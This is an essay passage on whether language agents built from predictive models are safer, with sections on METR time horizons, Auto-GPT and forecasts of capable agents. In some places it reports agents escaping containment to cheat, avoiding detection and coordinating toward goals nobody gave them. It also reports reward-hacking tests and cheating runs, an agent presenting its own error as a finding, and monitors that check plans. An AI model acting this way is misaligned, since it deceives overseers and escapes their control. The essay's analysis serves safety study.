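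Written goals also avoid a common problem with rewards. Researchers who wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and the robot learned to flip the red brick over instead. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think a language agent told to "put the red brick on the blue one" would not make this mistake. In another case, an RL agent trained where keys were scarce and chests plentiful kept collecting keys even when it no longer needed them. A language agent could work out that keys are only useful for opening chests.

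They illustrate the possible benefit with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of about a 10% chance of catastrophe from losing control of human-level AI. Language agents might reduce this to about 2%, or to 0.05% on more optimistic assumptions. They got these figures by dividing Carlsmith's probabilities by factors chosen for illustration, so the figures show how large the benefit could be if the argument is right, but aren't evidence that it is.

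A related essay compares agents made by running a model in a loop with agents made by fine-tuning, which is further training of the model's parameters. In a loop, people can read and edit the agent's goals. Fine-tuning a model to get results may produce goals that nobody can read, and such a model might have reason to write misleading thoughts in its files. The essay therefore accepts fine-tuning for truthful, helpful answers to single questions, but opposes it for success at large tasks in the world. It also warns against testing thousands of loops and keeping whichever does best at one task, because that could also select for hidden goals.

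Developers have mostly gone against the essay's advice by training models on records of agents and rewarding them for completing tasks. The programs around the models can stay simple because most of what makes these agents good is in the models' parameters, where nobody can read it directly. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had warned that developers would invest in reinforcement learning if language agents performed worse.

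The good news therefore depended on agents being easy to build from a predictor. If a loop and a few examples had been enough for long tasks, developers would have had little reason to train models on results. They weren't enough, so developers did train on results, and the Lego problem has returned in a new form. A programming agent rewarded when its tests pass may learn to make them pass without fixing the program, even if it has clear instructions to fix it.

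Training has also weakened one of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's replies to critics. They argued that the underlying model couldn't easily pursue a secret goal, because nobody would tell it that its output was controlling an agent. Developers now train models inside the programs that run agents, so a model can learn much about its situation. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them. Reading the agents' instructions would not have revealed those goals.

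The agents' written plans may still have helped, and a record of their actions would too. Even when an agent's stated reasons are misleading, the loop has to produce each command as text before running it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested having a second model check every plan and block dangerous ones, much as Bengio's guardrail would. That check works better on commands with obvious effects, such as deleting a file, than on a long program whose purpose is hard to work out.

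## How soon capable agents follow strong predictors

How long people have to put such checks in place depends on when capable agents arrive. Conclusion 2 implies that capable agents should follow strong predictors quickly. If a model already knows how to plan, it needs only a good prompt and a good loop, and people can improve those much faster than they can train a new model. Someone can rewrite a prompt in a minute and see the result the same afternoon, while a large training run takes months. Without a data centre, a hundred hobbyists who each try one new loop a week would test 5,200 in a year.

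Trying 5,200 loops will help the hobbyists only if at least one loop can work. If the missing skill has to be in the model's parameters, none of the loops will produce an agent.

### Forecasts from 2022 and 2023

The Minus One published one of the clearest early forecasts about capable agents on 16 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT came out. The author wrote that such agents were "not 10 year tech" and might already be possible with off-the-shelf tools. The example was a customer-service agent in a ReAct loop that could search the company's documents, look up facts about a client, run Python programs, send messages and pass difficult cases to a person. The author expected "increasingly surprising and useful applications" within months, and thought the method could in principle handle any work done by manipulating symbols on a computer.

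But the author thought a prompt alone probably wouldn't get GPT-3 to handle the customer-service example consistently, and called training a model for its task "the hard part". The author expected that the best results would probably come from reinforcement learning on whatever the user cared about, such as how many readers of an advertisement bought something. The forecast date was too early, but the author was nearly right that agents would need this kind of training.

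*The Agency Overhang*, an essay from April 2023, coined the term. GPT-4 beat people at many tasks that a person can do quickly, but it was bad at work that requires planning many steps, such as running a software company or a research programme on cancer treatments. The author feared that this gap would close within weeks or months, or even suddenly during one training run, and that people would underestimate how fast a fairly harmless system could become dangerous.

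The author didn't claim to know what would close the gap. It might be more training on similar text, a new training method, new kinds of data or better loops. The argument therefore still holds if any one of these fails, but it gives no date. It implies that the change will be fast once it starts, but that could be after a ten-year wait.

Loops were a particular worry because anyone can write one. The loops of 2023 worked with any model, so hobbyists could try each new model in every loop on the day it came out. A developer that had tested only the bare model wouldn't know what the combination could do. A model that was good at programming might also write better loops for itself, which would take little compute. The author didn't expect this to work yet, since models were still far worse programmers than people. The essay recommends that companies stop training more powerful language models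 and study agents built from weak ones, such as GPT-3.

*On AutoGPT*, written at about the same time, starts from the same worry but recommends nearly the opposite. It argues that if people are certain to turn models into agents, it's better that they do it now, while the models are weak, so that agents improve gradually and early accidents serve as warnings. Both recommendations would keep the gap between models and agents small, the first by holding back models and the second by building agents sooner. But everyone who experiments with weak agents also learns how to build strong ones. The second approach also works only if loops can close most of the gap. If they can't, years of experiments with loops will leave the gap as wide as before, and people may conclude that agents are harmless.

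### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

The first big public test came in the spring of 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, a game designer, released Auto-GPT, which soon became the most popular project on the code-sharing site GitHub. BabyAGI was the program that a venture capitalist had got GPT-4 to write, in about three days. Both used GPT-4 to manage a to-do list:

1. The user types in a goal, such as researching the market for a product.
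2. The model breaks the goal into tasks and puts them in order.
3. The model works on the first task, and may call other software, such as a web browser.
4. The program stores the result in a memory outside the prompt.
5. The model decides whether the task is finished, adds any new tasks, reorders the list and starts on the next one.

Auto-GPT is more ambitious than ReAct because the model also has to evaluate its own progress. The household game in the ReAct tests signals when a task is complete, but Auto-GPT gets no such signal when its market research is good enough. The model may therefore stop with the task half finished, or continue indefinitely after the work is good enough.

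Seth Herd responded that April with ten quick predictions in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*. Herd thought it very likely that such loops would "dramatically enhance the effective intelligence" of the model inside them, because they added abilities that human thought depends on, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking progress and remembering what has already happened. The first versions were error-prone, but people had built them in days, so improvements would probably be easy too. Herd expected that within a year the internet would be full of bots thinking things up and doing them.

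*On AutoGPT* says the program had so far accomplished "absolutely nothing", though it concedes that some users found it handy for market research. Auto-GPT lost focus, got stuck repeating itself and left tasks unfinished. Most of the favourable reports were about jobs that GPT-4 could do without it. Somebody had also made ChaosGPT, a copy of Auto-GPT with instructions to destroy humanity, but it was far too incompetent to make any progress.

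*On AutoGPT* predicts that these systems will stay severely limited in the short term and that versions built on GPT-5 will be much more robust. Both predictions held up well. The writer Sarah Constantin had argued that dangerous agents needed two things nobody was close to building: a causal model of the world, and goals that survive a change in how the system understands the world. The essay replies that if wrapping a model in code doesn't supply such goals in a day, "the whole internet tinkering at this for years" will. That prediction held up less well, because most of the later progress came from companies that trained new models, while the code loops around them stayed simple.

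Herd reviewed the predictions in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* after the release of the first models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Progress had been "a bit slower than I expected", mainly for two reasons. First, models were worse at step-by-step reasoning than Herd had expected, because people don't write down enough of their own reasoning for a model to learn it from ordinary text. Fixing this took special training. Second, agents had trouble with web pages. A language model should be able to read a page's code, but that code is often messy, and developers spent a lot of time working around failures until models could process pages as images. Herd adds that people had been more enthusiastic about improving models than about improving agents.

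These explanations have different implications for the 2022 argument. If web pages were the main obstacle, the only mistake was underestimating some engineering, and premise 3 needs a small correction. If models hadn't learned to reason from ordinary text, premise 1 has a more serious problem, because the skill that a loop was supposed to draw out was missing or weak. Herd gives more weight to the reasoning problem, and the later growth of RL suggests that this is right.

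### How much a finished model can gain

Auto-GPT was built hastily, so its failure doesn't show how much a careful developer could add to the same model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate this from published results in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They considered five kinds of improvement: tools, prompting methods, programs around the model (often called scaffolding), picking the best of several answers, and generating new data for further training. Each kind helps with different tasks, so they converted the improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to raise performance by the same amount without the improvement.

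Most of the improvements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. If developers quadruple their training compute every year, a fivefold gain equals about 14 months of that growth and a twentyfold gain about 26 months. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training.

This is decent evidence for a modest overhang, since a cheap addition could bring an ability forward by a year or two. But we can't simply multiply the gains together. If a model with a calculator already gets nearly every answer right, picking the best of ten adds almost nothing. And a gain on a benchmark of short questions may not carry over to tasks that take a week. The cost estimate is the most outdated part, because large-scale RL, the most important addition since 2023, is expensive.

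More recent measurements suggest that people have already achieved most of the gains available from a better loop. In a February note, METR (2026), the research organisation whose data Ord analysed, compared its own default loops with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. One of METR's loops is plain ReAct, and the other also makes a second model call for advice before each action. Neither company's program beat METR's loops in tests with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

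Gundlach, Brown and colleagues find that scaffolding has a large effect on performance. They warn, however, that they measured everything against one particular loop, and that many of the other loops would have looked far better against a baseline with no tools. These results are consistent if a simple loop with a good set of tools improves performance enormously and later refinements add little. Gundlach and colleagues don't have enough data over time to tell whether loops have been improving. Simple loops may do so well now because companies train their models to work in them.

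### Measuring agents by the length of a task

METR has produced the most widely used measure of how agents improve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and generally takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that falls as tasks get longer. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

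P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, T₅₀ is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals T₅₀, the formula gives one half.

GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success on tasks near that length varied widely from task to task. Among tasks that take people between an hour and a half and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is measured in the time people need, and agents usually finish several times faster. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so a horizon of eight hours is closer to a new freelancer's day of work than to a day's work by someone who knows the code well.

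| Model | Released | METR's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The figures come from different versions of METR's tasks, so only the large differences are informative. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a new set of tasks in January, most stayed within their earlier margins of error, but those margins are wide. For Opus 4.5, the 95% interval ran from under two hours to over twenty. In a note on the measure's limits (METR 2026), one of its main authors complains that many people overstate its precision.

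When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little more than tripled each year. Progress then sped up. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit for models since 2023 has a doubling time of about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. That is roughly sevenfold growth a year, with a range of about fivefold to elevenfold.

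By this measure, agents could complete software tasks that take a person eight hours with a success rate of about 50% by February 2026. That was five years and nine months after GPT-3 and a little under three years after GPT-4. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months from GPT-4's four minutes, they would not have reached eight hours until March 2027.

When capable agents arrive depends a lot on how reliable they have to be. METR first reported a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, but an 80% horizon of only about an hour. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at more than four and a half hours. So in February, someone who needed an agent to succeed at a day's work four times in five still did not have one.

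METR can no longer measure the best models well. In March, METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons, which cut some of them, including Opus 4.6's, by up to 20%. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Cheating is also a problem. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers threw out at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes.

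METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, concludes that agents also finish longer software projects, which would take experts days or weeks, when progress is easy to check. In the MirrorCode benchmark, agents rebuild a complex program without seeing its source code, and they succeed at some jobs that would take a person weeks. Agents did much worse on tasks that needed strategic judgement or an understanding of what an opponent might do.

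### Why it took years

One explanation is that the 2022 argument was right but early, because GPT-3 and GPT-4 weren't strong enough predictors. On this view, the length of task that agents could handle rose sharply once errors became rare enough. The best evidence is that the time horizon grew about thirtyfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Better prediction probably explains much of that growth, since *The Agency Overhang* said that, to its author's knowledge, nobody had yet fine-tuned a language model to act coherently in a loop like Auto-GPT's. However, GPT-4 had also learned to follow instructions.

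If this explanation is right, the delay should shrink. A much stronger base model should act well in an old agent loop with a few examples and little training as an agent. It should also do most of the work that people write about well, whether or not a program can check the results.

Another explanation is that agents came from new training, which would make the argument wrong about the cause even if it was roughly right about the outcome. The best evidence for this is GPT-4. METR still put its horizon at about four minutes on the tasks it introduced in 2026, although people had learned a great deal about loops in the previous three years. METR didn't design its loop around GPT-4, and a more suitable one might have doubled or tripled the figure, but reaching eight hours would require a 120-fold increase.

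The timing of the acceleration supports the same conclusion. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, links the faster pace to the growth of RL. A company that spends 1% of its training compute on RL can increase that tenfold at little extra cost. Once RL takes up half the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does. The post therefore predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. If new training is the cause, agents should also improve fastest where developers can build practice tasks and check the results automatically, and a new base model without such training should still fail at long tasks. METR's measure can't show whether the slowdown has begun, because its tasks are too short for the newest models.

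Better prediction and new training may also both have been necessary. To separate their effects, researchers would need at least four systems, with a little and a lot of agent training applied to both a weak and a strong predictor. Companies mostly release the weak predictor with little agent training and, a few years later, the strong one with a lot. The difference between those two could come from either cause, or from training that works only because the predictor is strong. Experiments support the last possibility, since small models improved most from RL on problems they could already solve occasionally.

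This mixed explanation predicts that the same RL training will produce a much better agent from a strong predictor than from a weak one, and that skills trained on checkable tasks will transfer only partly to other work. It fits the evidence best, partly because it rules out so little. The claim that agents needed only better prompts and loops fits worst, because people searched hard for these and the ones they found didn't bring GPT-4 close to doing a day's work.

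### Forecasts at the end of 2026

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its AI forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They mean roughly that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

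Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the same report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its safety policy.

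Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. The forecasters' own model had also given a speed-up this large by November less than a 4% chance. When they kept only the runs that matched the new estimate, the median date was February 2027, but this relies on a model that had just forecast badly. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from the second half of 2027 to mid-2028.

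The group's earlier work shows how quickly such dates can move. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. By April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they no longer wanted to rely on METR's time horizons alone, because nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace those programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

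If the November forecast is right, very capable agents will arrive soon. That wouldn't vindicate the 2022 reasoning that an existing predictor needs only a better prompt, because the forecast depends on AI speeding up the research that produces better AI, including better training.

### Agents in ordinary work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to get models to do its own staff's jobs. A score of 100% means the work is good enough to hand the task over to a model. In October, the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1, asked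 for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, included too much information.

The graphic is a problem for premise 2 because the model didn't produce good work even with examples of it in the prompt. The experiment is a problem for premise 4 because each step looked reasonable, but the agent failed to notice that an early choice had ruined the result, a kind of mistake that is especially harmful in long tasks.

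Models are improving at this work, however. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and the staff now partly automate it. Still, Hong (2026) tested six models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

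Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked results and open-ended ones. In their tests, frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. We would expect this gap if much of the agents' skill came from training on checkable tasks. But open-ended work may simply be harder, for people as well as for models, which makes this weaker evidence than it seems. A fairer comparison would match checkable and open-ended tasks by how long they take people and how often people fail at them.

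Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They differ from the shortest forecasts mainly in thinking that people and organisations will adapt more slowly than the technology improves. In medicine, one of their examples, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. Even if an agent could do a chemist's job tomorrow, its drugs would need those trials unless somebody also found a faster way to test them.
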